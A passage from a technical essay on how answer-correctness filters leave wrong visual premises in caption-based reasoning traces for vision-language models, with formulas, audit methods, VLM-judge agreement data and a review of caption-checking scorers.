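The contamination rate, the share of kept traces that contain a wrong visual premise, depends on how often captions are wrong and how often a wrong caption still leads to the right answer. Let:

- e be the share of captions with a decisive error, meaning an error in a detail that the reasoning uses;
- a be the teacher's chance of answering correctly when the caption has no such error;
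- b be its chance of answering correctly when the caption has one.

A fraction e·b of all traces come from a wrong caption and pass the check. A fraction (1 − e)·a come from a good caption and pass. By Bayes' rule, the contamination rate is

C = e·b / [e·b + (1 − e)·a].

To see how this works, take some illustrative numbers, which are not measurements. Suppose 30% of captions contain a decisive error, and the teacher is right 85% of the time with a true premise and 35% of the time with a false one. Out of 1,000 traces, we would expect:

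| Caption | Right answer, kept | Wrong answer, discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisive error | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| Decisive error | 105 | 195 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The check halves the contamination rate, from 30% to 15%. But 105 of the 700 traces it keeps still rely on a false claim about the image, even though all 700 reach the correct answer.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

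C / (1 − C) = [e / (1 − e)] × (b / a).

Keeping only traces with the right answer multiplies the odds of a wrong caption by b/a, where b is the chance that a trace with a wrong caption reaches the right answer and a is the chance that a trace with a good caption does. If b were 0, no kept trace would have a wrong caption. If b equaled a, the check would leave the proportion of wrong captions unchanged. Every route described above raises b.

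A high pass rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose leakage through the caption raises b from 35% to 70% and changes nothing else. The pass rate rises from 70% to about 80%, but contamination also rises, from 15% to 26%. If knowing the answer also helped the captioner cut decisive errors from 30% to 20%, the pass rate would be 82% and contamination 17%. Someone looking only at pass rates could hardly distinguish these two outcomes.

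The calculation doesn't count errors that the reasoning never uses, and it assumes that a teacher with a good caption invents nothing. Including unused errors or invented details would raise the figure. But the calculation also counts some clean traces as contaminated, because a teacher that answers from general knowledge may never repeat the caption's error.

### What more samples do

Developers often sample several traces per question and keep one that passes, as Deng and colleagues did with four traces from each caption. This gives good captions more chances to produce a correct answer, but it does the same for bad ones. With k independent samples, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − a)^k for a good caption and 1 − (1 − b)^k for a bad one. These expressions replace a and b in the formula. With the same illustrative numbers:

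| Samples per caption | Questions with a kept trace | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 15% |
| 2 | 86% | 20% |
| 4 | 95% | 26% |
| 8 | 99% | 29% |
| Limit as samples increase | 100% | 30% |

With enough samples, every question gets a trace that passes, so the check no longer filters out any bad captions and contamination returns to the captions' 30% error rate. Going from one sample to four adds about 246 questions per 1,000 to the dataset, and more than half of those, about 141, come from captions with a decisive error.

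If the builder instead keeps every correct trace, taking four samples from each caption would yield about four times as many correct traces from both good and bad captions, so the share from bad captions stays at 15%. Bad captions still contribute to more of the questions than with one sample, but each contributes fewer traces than a good caption. Capping the number of traces per question pushes the bad captions' share back up towards 30%, because good captions reach the cap first while bad ones can still add traces.

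The 26% figure assumes that every bad caption gives the teacher the same 35% chance of reaching the right answer on each attempt. Real captions probably vary a lot. A competent teacher gets the right answer nearly every time when the captioner shifts both ends of the ruler line, but almost never when it misplaces only one end. In the extreme case, 35% of bad captions always lead to the right answer and the other 65% never do. Resampling then adds no contaminated questions. It only adds questions with good captions that the teacher first got wrong, and contamination with four samples falls to 13%.

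In Deng and colleagues' test with 100 questions, the teacher worked from one set of captions and answered 33 correctly with one attempt, 37 within two and 44 within four. If every attempt at every question had an independent 33% chance of success, we would expect about 55 within two attempts and 80 within four. So success depended much more on the question and its caption than on luck in sampling. These figures mix good captions with bad ones, so we can't use them to tell whether a rate nearer 13% or 26% is more realistic for OpenVLThinker's data. A builder could get closer to an answer by recording how many of each question's samples pass, then inspecting the captions where only one did.

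### Why a vote doesn't fix the caption

With majority voting, the builder samples several traces from a caption and keeps one only if most of them reach the label. This removes many lucky guesses. With the illustrative numbers and five independent samples, requiring at least three correct answers reduces contamination to about 9%, because a teacher with a 35% chance of success on each sample is unlikely to succeed at least three times.

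However, a vote can remove only errors that differ between samples, and all five traces share the caption's mistakes. Given the caption that shifts both ends of the ruler line, five traces that reason carefully will all reach 4 cm. Their agreement confirms only that the answer follows from the caption. If anything, the vote favours captions whose errors leave the answer unchanged, because traces agree more consistently on these than on captions whose errors make the problem confusing.

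Generating a new caption for each sample would help if captioning errors were random, but they may be systematic. In an experiment in *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026), three VLMs received an image, a question and their own earlier reasoning, and had to revise that reasoning without being told where it was wrong. On RealWorldQA, a benchmark of spatial questions about real scenes, revision raised InternVL's accuracy but lowered Qwen's and Llama's. The paper attributes this to systematic limits in how the models perceive images, as well as the randomness of sampling. Accuracy is an indirect measure of perception, and revision can also damage sound reasoning, so the experiment doesn't settle whether captioning errors are systematic. But if a captioner consistently confuses two adjacent tick marks, its new captions will mostly repeat the error, and captions from a different model would be a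 better test.

### Where the answer check works

The check works best when the answer is a long number that depends on every reading in a different way. Suppose a price board shows adult tickets at £7.35 and child tickets at £4.60, and the question asks for the cost of 14 adult and 9 child tickets. The answer is £144.30. If the captioner reads £7.35 as £7.85, the total becomes £151.30. If it swaps the two prices, the total becomes £130.55. The check rejects the trace in both cases. Two misreadings could still cancel, but only if they were in opposite directions and the error in the adult price was exactly 9/14 of the error in the child price. For prices in whole pence, the smallest such errors are 9p in the adult price and 14p in the child price.

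The different multipliers matter as much as the length of the number. If the question asked for the total price of one adult and one child ticket, swapping the two prices would not change the answer. For questions like the original one, b might be 5% instead of 35% (again as an illustration), which would make contamination about 2.5% with one sample per caption.

A multiple-choice question can also be a good test if the likely misreadings lead to different options. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues show two models answering a question about two crossing lines, where angle 1 is 50° and the task is to find angle 2. The angles lie opposite each other in the figure, so angle 2 is also 50°. Both models misread them as adjacent, subtracted 50 from 180 and chose 130°. The answer check would have discarded both traces because that option is wrong.

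*Hierarchical Process Reward Models are Symbolic Vision Learners* (2025) describes similar failures on MathVerse, where a model misidentifies a vertex or an angle at the start and the rest of its reasoning fails. The paper selected these cases to show what its own model gets right, so they don't measure how often an early misreading leads to a wrong answer, but they suggest that geometry questions can be sensitive to errors in perception. Deng and colleagues got fewer correct traces from Geometry3K, a dataset of geometry problems, than from TabMWP, a set of simpler word problems about tables, and suggested that information lost in captioning was partly responsible. The final-answer check may have removed traces with wrong image details there, although harder reasoning would also reduce the yield.

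The final-answer check discards many more traces from questions that are sensitive to the image than from other questions, so the dataset shifts towards questions for which a right answer is weak evidence that the premises are correct. A low yield from geometry and a high yield from yes/no questions about charts therefore don't show that the chart captions were better.

The answer check also discards traces built on correct image details. A teacher may read the correct ticket prices from a good caption and set up the right calculation, but write £143.30 because of a slip in the addition. In the illustrative table, this happens to 105 traces out of 1,000, which is 35% of all discarded traces and equal to the number of contaminated traces that pass. Resampling recovers most of the questions lost to arithmetic slips, since a teacher with a good caption will usually get the sum right on another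 attempt. It is a sensible response to these slips as long as the builder can tell which captions are good without relying on the final answer.

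## Measuring how many kept traces rest on wrong image details

To calculate the contamination rate with the formula in the previous section, a builder needs to know how often the captions are wrong and how often a wrong caption still leads to the right answer. It is easier to measure the rate directly by comparing a sample of the kept traces with their images. An outsider can do this for any published dataset that includes the traces, questions and images.

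### An audit in five steps

1. Draw a random sample of traces that passed the answer check and any later filters.
2. Split each trace into steps.
3. Label the perception steps, which make a claim about the image.
4. Compare each perception step with the image.
5. For each wrong premise, record whether the reasoning used it.

The share of false-positive traces in the sample is an estimate of the contamination rate. For the ruler trace from the first section, with the wrong material included, the record would look like this:

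| Claim in the trace | Type | True of the image? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler is wooden | Perception | No | No |
| The line starts at 1 cm | Perception | No | Yes |
| The line ends at 5 cm | Perception | No | Yes |
| 5 − 1 = 4, so the line is 4 cm long | Reasoning | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Traces kept for the same question share an image and usually a caption, so they tend to be wrong together. Reading 200 traces from 50 questions therefore gives less information than reading 200 traces from 200 questions. It is better to read one trace per question and select questions with probability proportional to their number of kept traces. It also helps to sample each source dataset separately, because the combined data can mix charts, geometry and photographs, and a single average may hide one very bad source.

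Splitting a trace by sentence is quick but can hide premises. For example, "The line runs from 1 cm to 5 cm, so it is 4 cm long" contains two premises and an inference. An annotator who has to give the whole sentence one label may call it reasoning, and then nobody checks the two readings against the image. Splitting the sentence into single claims avoids this. The annotator should also list unstated premises.

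**Labelling.** A step's wording doesn't reliably show whether it reads the image or infers something from earlier steps. R1-Onevision used a model to replace mentions of the description with mentions of the image, and a phrase like "the radius is therefore 2" can make a reading of the image look like an inference. A better test is whether the claim follows from the question and the earlier steps. If it doesn't, and it concerns the image, someone needs to check it against the image.

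Annotators should look at the image before they see the caption, because a fluent caption can lead them to expect what it describes. They also need a preset tolerance for measurements and a category for images too unclear to judge. The auditor can then report the rate twice, counting the unclear cases first as right and then as wrong. Once the labels are final, the auditor can use the caption to help determine whether the captioner or the teacher introduced a false claim.

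Annotators who know that every trace in the sample has the right answer may judge the traces too leniently. Mixing in unmarked traces that the answer check rejected reduces this risk and lets the auditor compare the two groups. If wrong premises are about as common in the kept traces as in the rejected ones, the answer check does little to remove them.

### From 200 traces to a rate

Suppose an auditor reads 200 traces and finds that 30 are false-positive traces. The estimated contamination rate is 30/200, or 15%, but another random sample would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed share p in a sample of n traces, it runs between

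[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.15 and n = 200, the interval is about 11% to 21%. In a dataset of 200,000 traces, the size of Vision-R1's, that would mean between roughly 21,000 and 41,000 false-positive traces.

| Traces read | False-positive traces | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| 200 | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |
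| 800 | 120 | 15% | 13% to 18% |

Halving the width of the interval requires reading about four times as many traces. The size of the dataset hardly affects the width, as long as the dataset is much larger than the sample.

Finding no bad traces in a small sample is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. The highest contamination rate that still leaves a 5% chance of drawing n clean traces in a row is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A builder who checks 30 traces and finds nothing wrong therefore can't rule out a contamination rate of almost 10%. With 200 clean traces, that limit falls to about 1.5%.

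These intervals account only for sampling error. If annotators consistently overlook misread tick marks, a larger sample will narrow the intervals without correcting the undercount.

### Using a model as the judge

Checking long traces against images by hand is slow, so researchers may want a VLM to do it. Uppaal and colleagues tested how well VLMs do this, using a method that needs no extra training or reference description of the image.

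The judge receives the image, the question and the reasoning chain. It first describes the image briefly, a step the researchers added so that its labels would rest on the image and not on general expectations. It then labels each sentence as perception or reasoning, and each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful. The prompt instructs it not to evaluate the final answer. From these labels the researchers calculate the Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR) over a whole benchmark:

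UPR = unfaithful sentences / perception sentences.

In one of their examples, the question is which of two solutions contains more solute. The chain counts 5 particles in solution A and 4 in solution B, and concludes that A has more. The annotation marks one of the chain's two perception sentences as unfaithful, so its rate is 50%. If the count for B is wrong and B really has 3 particles, the answer is still A.

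To check the judges, Uppaal and colleagues took 300 questions from the benchmark MMEvalPro, 100 from each of its three sources, and had ThinkLite-VL answer them. Two human annotators, both authors of the paper, counted the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in each chain. The researchers then compared their counts with each judge's, using an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement:

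| Judge | Counting unfaithful steps | Counting perception steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The researchers regard anything above 0.6 as acceptable. The better judges come close to the humans in identifying which steps describe the image, but agree with them much less about which of those descriptions are wrong, which is the task an audit depends on.

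Agreement also varied with the source of the questions. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the correlation on unfaithful steps was 0.73 for questions from MathVista and 0.56 for ScienceQA. For MMMU, the paper gives 0.82 in one table and 0.70 in another. Changing the prompt made little difference. The overall correlation was 0.66 without the initial description and 0.65 when the judge also had to justify each label.

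An auditor needs to know what share of bad traces the judge catches and what share of good ones it correctly passes, and neither can be worked out from these correlations. They compare counts per chain, so a judge and a human who each find one unfaithful step are treated as agreeing even if they picked different steps. In its usual form, this type of correlation, ICC(3,1), also ignores a constant difference. A judge that found exactly one more error than the humans in every chain would score 1, even though it would flag every clean chain.

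Humans still need to check a model's labels when a second model agrees with them. Uppaal and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for unfaithful steps and scored it against labels from Claude 4 Sonnet. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 97.8 out of 100, but both models scored only 0.66 to 0.69 in the comparison with humans. The two measures are on different scales, but the contrast suggests that these models may share mistakes. ThinkLite-VL's F1 score was only 30.8 when the researchers prompted it to find the unfaithful steps, so a small student model is a poor choice for checking its own traces.

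Longer traces are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of correct perception steps, independently of one another, it will flag 9% of clean traces with three perception steps but 46% of those with twenty. The chains in the human check averaged 5.7 steps, just over three of them perception steps. Traces in the style of DeepSeek-R1 can be far longer, so a judge that does well on short chains may flag a large share of a clean caption-based dataset.

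Uppaal and colleagues wrote a second prompt to decide when a model should regenerate a step. This prompt counts an error only if the detail is "relevant or important to the question or reasoning". Running both prompts on the same traces would roughly separate important errors from minor ones. The comparison wouldn't show exactly which wrong details the reasoning used, since a detail can be relevant to a question without entering the calculation.

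### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If an auditor knows the judge's error rates for whole traces, the share of flagged traces can be converted into an estimate of the contamination rate. Let q be the share of traces the judge flags, s the share of bad traces it catches and t the share of good traces it clears. With a contamination rate of C, the flagged share is

q = sC + (1 − t)(1 − C),

which gives

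C = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 20% of traces, catches 80% of bad ones and clears 90% of good ones. The corrected rate is 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. For 1,000 traces, the numbers are:

| Trace | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 114 | 29 | 143 |
| Good | 86 | 771 | 857 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The flagged share is fairly close to the true rate because the 29 missed traces partly offset the 86 false alarms. But the flags are much less reliable for individual traces, since 43% of the flagged traces are good.

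The corrected rate is also very sensitive to how many good traces the judge clears. With 20% of traces flagged:

| Bad traces caught | Good traces cleared | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 90% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 85% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.0% |
| 70% | 90% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 12.5% |

A ten-point change in the share of bad traces caught moves the estimate by only about two points, while a five-point change in the share of good traces cleared moves it by about six. The second change has a larger effect because most traces are good, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many flags.

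An auditor therefore has to measure the judge's error rates carefully, on traces from the same dataset. Suppose humans have identified 100 good traces and the judge clears 90 of them. The 95% interval for the share it clears is about 83% to 94%. Even if everything else were known exactly, the corrected contamination rate could then be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. The auditor would get a narrower range by having humans label 200 random traces without using a judge.

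A better way to combine the two is to have the judge sort the traces and then have humans read some from each pile. Suppose the judge flags 20% of the whole dataset. Humans read 100 random flagged traces and find 57 bad ones, then read 100 random cleared traces and find 4. The contamination rate is

0.20 × 0.57 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 14.6%,

with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 18%. This is somewhat narrower than the interval from 200 traces chosen without the judge, for the same amount of human reading. It also doesn't depend on any assumed error rates for the judge. A poor judge makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate, because humans check both piles.

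### What researchers have measured so far

The papers that introduced Vision-R1, OpenVLThinker, R1-Onevision and VLAA-Thinking do not report a contamination rate for their caption-based traces. The three studies below provide indirect evidence. In the first two, the models saw the image. In the third, the models answered from captions, but the researchers were evaluating the models, not building a training dataset.

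Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) had earlier counted false positives in text-only mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, they estimated that 8% of their model's right answers had incomplete or incorrect reasoning.

#### Rates per perception step

Uppaal and colleagues measured four VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each, using Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. All four started from the same Qwen2.5-VL base and were then trained to reason.

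| Model | Benchmark | UPR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 | 30.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 | 41.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 | 50.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro, perception questions | 13.4 | 78.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 | 55.3 |

The researchers conclude that final-answer accuracy doesn't track how faithfully a model describes the image, and the table is consistent with this. On MMVP, the most accurate model also had the highest share of unfaithful steps. ThinkLite-VL had its lowest share on the benchmark where it answered the fewest questions correctly. OpenVLThinker is the only one of the four models whose training included supervised traces, but one model isn't enough to tell whether those traces caused its higher share.

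The answer check works on individual traces, though, and averages like these can hide a link at that level. It would be useful for a dataset builder to compare a model's right and wrong answers to the same set of questions, but the published rates pool the two groups.

They also count steps, whereas a contamination rate counts traces, and the two can differ widely. In the human check on 300 chains, both annotators found an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps per chain, or about 180 in total, with a maximum of 8 in any one chain. If the errors were concentrated in as few chains as that maximum allows, about 8% of chains would contain at least one. If they were spread across as many chains as possible, about 58% would. A UPR is therefore a poor guide to how many traces are bad unless the researchers also report how the errors cluster.

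#### Wrong premises behind right answers

Kanade and Ganu came closer to measuring a contamination rate because they looked at right answers separately. They collected 150 diagram puzzles, 135 from the benchmark LogicVista and 15 from MathVista. They chose the kind of puzzles used in intelligence tests because these need little specialist knowledge, which makes it easier to separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. For each image, they wrote a second question that tested only perception, such as how many triangles the figure contains.

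Claude Sonnet-3.5 did best, answering about 41% of the reasoning questions correctly. The researchers checked its responses by hand and marked errors of perception, reasoning and arithmetic. Among its correct answers, 29.0% contained a perception error, about 16% contained reasoning or arithmetic errors but no perception error, and only 54.8% contained none of the three.

The paper doesn't state how many right answers this covers. The number is probably 62, since the two percentages fit 18 and 34 out of 62, and 62 is about 41% of 150. If so, the 95% interval for the share with perception errors is about 19% to 41%.

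An annotator can use the replacement test from the first section to decide whether the reasoning used a wrong premise. In one of their cases, a circle moves between the top left and top right corners in a sequence of boxes. GPT-4o wrote that it moves through all four corners, in the order top right, top left, bottom left, bottom right. It put the circle at the bottom right of the fifth box, predicted top right for the next one and chose option C, which was correct. The test replaces "bottom right" with either of the corners the circle really visits. GPT-4o's rule then predicts top left from the top right, or bottom left from the top left. Neither is the top right corner that it used to pick option C, so the reasoning relied on the misreading.

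The 29% rate of wrong premises among right answers is not a reliable estimate for a caption-based dataset. The puzzles were hard for the model and had few answer options, so luck probably accounts for many of the right answers. Numerical chart questions would be harder to answer correctly by luck. But Claude Sonnet-3.5 could look at each puzzle while reasoning, while a text-only teacher has no way to correct a bad caption.

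#### Right answers from captions that failed a check

*Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) includes the test closest to caption bridging. A VLM describes a physics or geometry diagram without seeing the question, then answers the question from its own description, without the image. GPT-4V compares each description with one written by a human and passes it only if the description of the scene, the explanation of the principles involved and the list of values are all correct.

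Jaiswal and colleagues report how many captions passed and how many answers were right, but not how the two overlap. Subtraction still gives a minimum. On Geometry3K, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.7% of questions correctly, while only 21.3% of its captions passed. Even if every caption that passed led to a right answer, the other 54.4 points must have come from captions that failed. So at least 72% of its right answers followed a failed caption. The same calculation for all five models gives:

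| Model, on Geometry3K | Captions passed (%) | Right answers (%) | Minimum share of right answers that followed a failed caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.3 | 75.7 | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0 | 44.0 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.7 | 31.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 9.7 | 31.3 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.0 | 28.3 | 65% |

The last model wrote the descriptions for Vision-R1, although there it also had the question. Gemini got only 16.7% of the Geometry3K questions right from their text alone, so it must have relied on its captions for most of its right answers, including many that failed the check.

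These figures can overstate how many traces rest on wrong image details. A caption can fail because it leaves out a value or names the wrong theorem, which isn't a claim about the image. The model may also never repeat the caption's error in its reasoning. Counting only captions with missing or wrong values gives a closer estimate. GPT-4V flagged such values in 79.7% of Gemini's failed captions, or about 63% of all Gemini's captions. By the same subtraction, at least half of Gemini's right answers followed a caption with a missing or wrong value.

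For other benchmarks, the minimum can be almost useless. On PhysReason, a set of physics problems, Gemini answered 63.8% correctly and 63.4% of its captions passed. The minimum share of correct answers with failed captions is below 1%, but the true share could be as high as 57%, because all of the 36.6% of captions that failed could have led to correct answers. Publishing whether the answer was correct and the caption passed for each question would remove this uncertainty without a new experiment.

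The human-written captions may also be an imperfect standard. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition geometry problems, Gemini answered 67.1% of questions correctly from its own captions and 49.3% from the human ones. The human captions may have left out details that Gemini's included, or Gemini may have worked out part of the solution in its caption, since the prompt asked for relevant theorems and a logical breakdown. In either case, a mismatch with the human caption doesn't prove that Gemini misread the diagram. Proving that would require checking Gemini's caption against the diagram itself.

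## Checking the image description before accepting a trace

A trace can reach the right answer from an image description that would fail a check, as many of Gemini's traces did on Geometry3K. A builder can therefore check the description too, and keep a trace only if the description passes and the final answer matches the label.

The formula for contamination extends easily to two gates. Let u be the share of captions with a decisive error that pass the new test, and v the share of captions without one that pass. Then

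C / (1 − C) = [e / (1 − e)] × (b / a) × (u / v).

In the earlier illustrative example, 15% of the traces that pass the answer check are contaminated. If the caption test passes 30% of bad captions and 90% of good ones, contamination falls to 5.6%, and the builder loses a tenth of the good traces. If the test passes both kinds equally often, the builder loses traces and contamination stays at 15%.

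The formula assumes that the two gates miss bad captions independently, which is optimistic. A caption test is likely to miss a small misreading, and the same misreading can disappear when the teacher rounds its answer.

### Perception verified self-training

*Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2026) presents two checks for self-training, in which a VLM learns from traces it wrote itself. The model has the image and writes its own description, so there is no text-only teacher.

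The prompt asks for a caption, reasoning and a conclusion, in that order. The caption must describe the image and transcribe all the text in it. This puts most claims about the image in one place, where a program can test them separately from the reasoning.

The training data has no correct captions for comparison, so the team designed PerceptEval, which gives each caption two scores:

- **Visual agreement.** FG-CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors, measures how closely the caption's vector matches the image's.
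- **Text agreement.** An optical character recognition (OCR) program extracts the text printed in the image. PerceptEval puts this text into a short sentence and measures how similar that sentence is in meaning to the caption.

A caption has to exceed a threshold on both scores. The thresholds depend on r, the share of the image's area that text covers:

text threshold = T × r

visual threshold = V × (1 − r)

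T and V are fixed maximum values. Setting them to 0.6 and 0.3, purely for illustration, gives:

| Image | Area covered by text | Text threshold | Visual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned page | 70% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Chart with many labels | 20% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Geometry diagram with a few labels | 3% | 0.02 | 0.29 |

This works reasonably well for a scanned page or a photograph without text. It works much less well for geometry, because a single printed number can determine the answer while covering almost none of the image, in which case the text test checks almost nothing.

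Sharma and colleagues sort the traces into three subsets:

| Caption | Answer | Subset | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Right | Easy | Training in both stages |
| Passes | Wrong | Medium | New reasoning in stage 2 |
| Fails | Right or wrong | Hard | Left out |

A trace with a correct answer but a rejected caption therefore goes into the hard subset, whereas the answer check alone would have kept it.

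In stage 1, the model writes traces for the whole training set, and the team fine-tunes it on the easy ones. The tuned model then writes new traces, and the cycle repeats until accuracy on validation questions stops improving. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model to avoid overfitting.

Stage 2 brings in the medium subset. The model receives the image, the question and the caption that passed, and writes new reasoning and a new conclusion. If the answer is now right, the team joins the new reasoning to the old caption and adds the result to the training data.

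This recovers some traces that failed through bad reasoning, but it relies heavily on the caption test. A wrong answer is itself evidence of a wrong caption, so the medium subset will usually contain a larger share of bad captions than the easy one. The same illustrative numbers, for 1,000 captions and assuming that second attempts succeed as often as first ones, give:

| Traces | Good caption | Bad caption | Share bad |
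|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 536 | 32 | 6% |
| Medium, before new reasoning | 94 | 58 | 38% |
| Medium, kept after new reasoning | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Easy and kept medium together | 616 | 52 | 8% |

A builder who uses this step could reasonably apply a stricter caption test to the medium subset than to the easy one.

### What the second gate changed

Sharma and colleagues trained and tested models on M3CoT, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open VLM, they compared several versions of the method:

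| Training | Language science (%) | Commonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, answer check only | 49.76 | 62.42 |
| Stage 1, both gates | 60.66 | 69.45 |
| Both gates, medium traces included from the start | 57.34 | 65.05 |
| Both gates, two stages | 64.93 | 72.74 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the filter. Adding the caption test raised accuracy by 10.9 points in language science and 7.0 points in commonsense. The language science percentages all fit a test of 211 questions, so the gain there is probably 23 questions, which is substantial but comes from a small test.

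On language science questions, where many images consist mainly of text, PerceptEval did better with only the OCR score than with only the FG-CLIP score (61.13% against 56.87%). FG-CLIP alone did better on commonsense questions, which mostly use photographs (69.89% against 60.44% for OCR alone).

The team also checked whether the filter had only selected better questions. They took the questions that survived the last round and trained the model to give just the final answers. It scored 45.34% in language science, so the traces mattered as well as the choice of questions.

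The full method's advantage was smaller with a stronger model. With LLaVA-v1.5-7B, it beat the better of two other self-training methods, STaR and R3V, by 4.3 to 14.7 points across four domains. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the margin was 1.8 to 3.7 points. The team ran STaR without its usual worked examples and R3V without its usual starting set of GPT-written traces, which may have weakened both.

None of these figures is a contamination rate. The team offers three other kinds of evidence that the traces describe images better.

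They tested the language science models on the OCR questions in HallusionBench, a benchmark of hallucination and visual illusion. The original model scored 37.76%, STaR 54.54%, R3V 55.24% and the new method 60.14%. These percentages fit a test of 143 questions, which would put the new method seven questions ahead of R3V. The test grades answers, not image descriptions.

The second piece of evidence comes from questions that every method had answered correctly. The team chose 50 of these for each of the four domains, and three experts ranked four anonymous rationales per question, from the new method, STaR, R3V and the original model. The new method ranked first in every domain. This design is good for comparing traces that checking the answer can't distinguish. However, the experts ranked the quality of the reasoning, and the team removed the new method's captions to keep the methods anonymous.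 The ranking therefore doesn't measure how many captions were true, or how many of the winning rationales still contained a false premise.

Third, the team checked PerceptEval itself. Three annotators judged 100 language science captions, 50 that it had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Sharma and colleagues report strong agreement and few bad captions among those accepted. But with only 50 accepted captions, even a perfect result couldn't rule out an error rate of almost 6%. Language science is also the domain where OCR helps most, so the result may not hold for geometry.

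During self-training, the hard subset in language science shrank from 45.82% of traces to 9.70%. The model may have learned to describe images more accurately. It may also have learned to write captions that PerceptEval scores highly, since each round trained it on captions that had passed. Having people judge a sample of captions from the first and last rounds would help distinguish these explanations.

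### Using the gate with a text-only teacher

Sharma and colleagues did not test this method on caption bridging. It would be easier to apply there in one respect, because the caption exists before the teacher starts. A builder can reject a caption before generating any traces from it, and one test covers every trace from that caption.

Other parts transfer less well to a text-only teacher. It can't look at the image, so a caption error that the check misses is more likely to end up in the reasoning. Stage 2 would also lose much of its purpose, because the teacher already works from the caption and giving it the same caption again amounts to taking another sample.

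PerceptEval also has a length limit of 248 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Sharma and colleagues' trained LLaVA model wrote short responses, averaging 69 to 94 tokens depending on the domain. But a text-only teacher needs a much fuller description, and a builder would have to split any description over the limit into parts to score all of it.

### A caption that says 40° when the image says 50°

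Suppose a diagram shows a triangle with an angle marked 50°, and the caption is correct except that it gives the angle as 40°. A useful caption test has to reject this caption.

FG-CLIP reduces the whole image to one vector, v, and the whole caption to another, t. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (v · t) / (|v| |t|).

One wrong digit in a long caption may barely change the score t, and the caption fails only if t falls below the threshold.

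FG-CLIP should handle details better than CLIP, the model it builds on. In *FG-CLIP*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it on long captions and on descriptions of individual image regions. They paired the region descriptions with false versions that kept the object's name but changed its attributes. However, they used these pairs to train the model to match text to regions, whereas PerceptEval matches a caption to the whole image.

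Evidence on related models suggests that the type of error matters a great deal. In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) collected results from tests in which a scorer must rate a correct caption above a slightly altered one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Error in the altered caption | CLIP (%) | LongCLIP (%) | BEiTScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 92.5 | 96.9 | 99.2 |
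| Wrong count, small numbers | 66.0 | 58.1 | 88.8 |
| Wrong spatial relation | 63.4 | 68.6 | 86.7 |
| Two objects swapped | 61.6 | 70.2 | 88.6 |
| Misquoted text from the image | 87.8 | 85.9 | 89.8 |

The CLIP and LongCLIP figures are for the larger versions. LongCLIP, like FG-CLIP, accepts longer text. Both models are good at detecting wrong objects but poor at detecting wrong counts or relations. BEiTScore, the team's own scorer, detects wrong counts and relations better. It processes the image and caption together and was trained partly on captions with these errors.

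The last row is some evidence for PerceptEval, because a printed "50°" is text in the image. But that test used photographs with captions short enough for CLIP, and it only required comparing two captions of the same image. PerceptEval has to separate good captions from bad ones across different images, which is harder. For example, on a test of wrong objects, LongCLIP picked the better caption of a pair 96.8% of the time, but its AUC, the chance that a random correct caption outscores a random wrong one, was only 80.0%.

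*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) reports that CLIPScore, a caption score based on CLIP, failed to rank the correct caption first in 46.34% of cases when the wrong captions shared most of their words with it. Human annotators failed in 15.4% of cases.

For left and right, the problem lies partly in how the image is compared with the caption. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten models of the CLIP type on photographs of two objects. When a model had to match a caption to either a photograph or its mirror image, its scores carried no usable information about which object was on the left. Yet a simple classifier trained on part of the same image vectors could tell left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy, so the vectors contained information that the comparison with a caption didn't recover. The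 researchers also searched a million captions for wording that would help, but nine of the ten models stayed near chance, so rewording the captions is unlikely to fix such a score.

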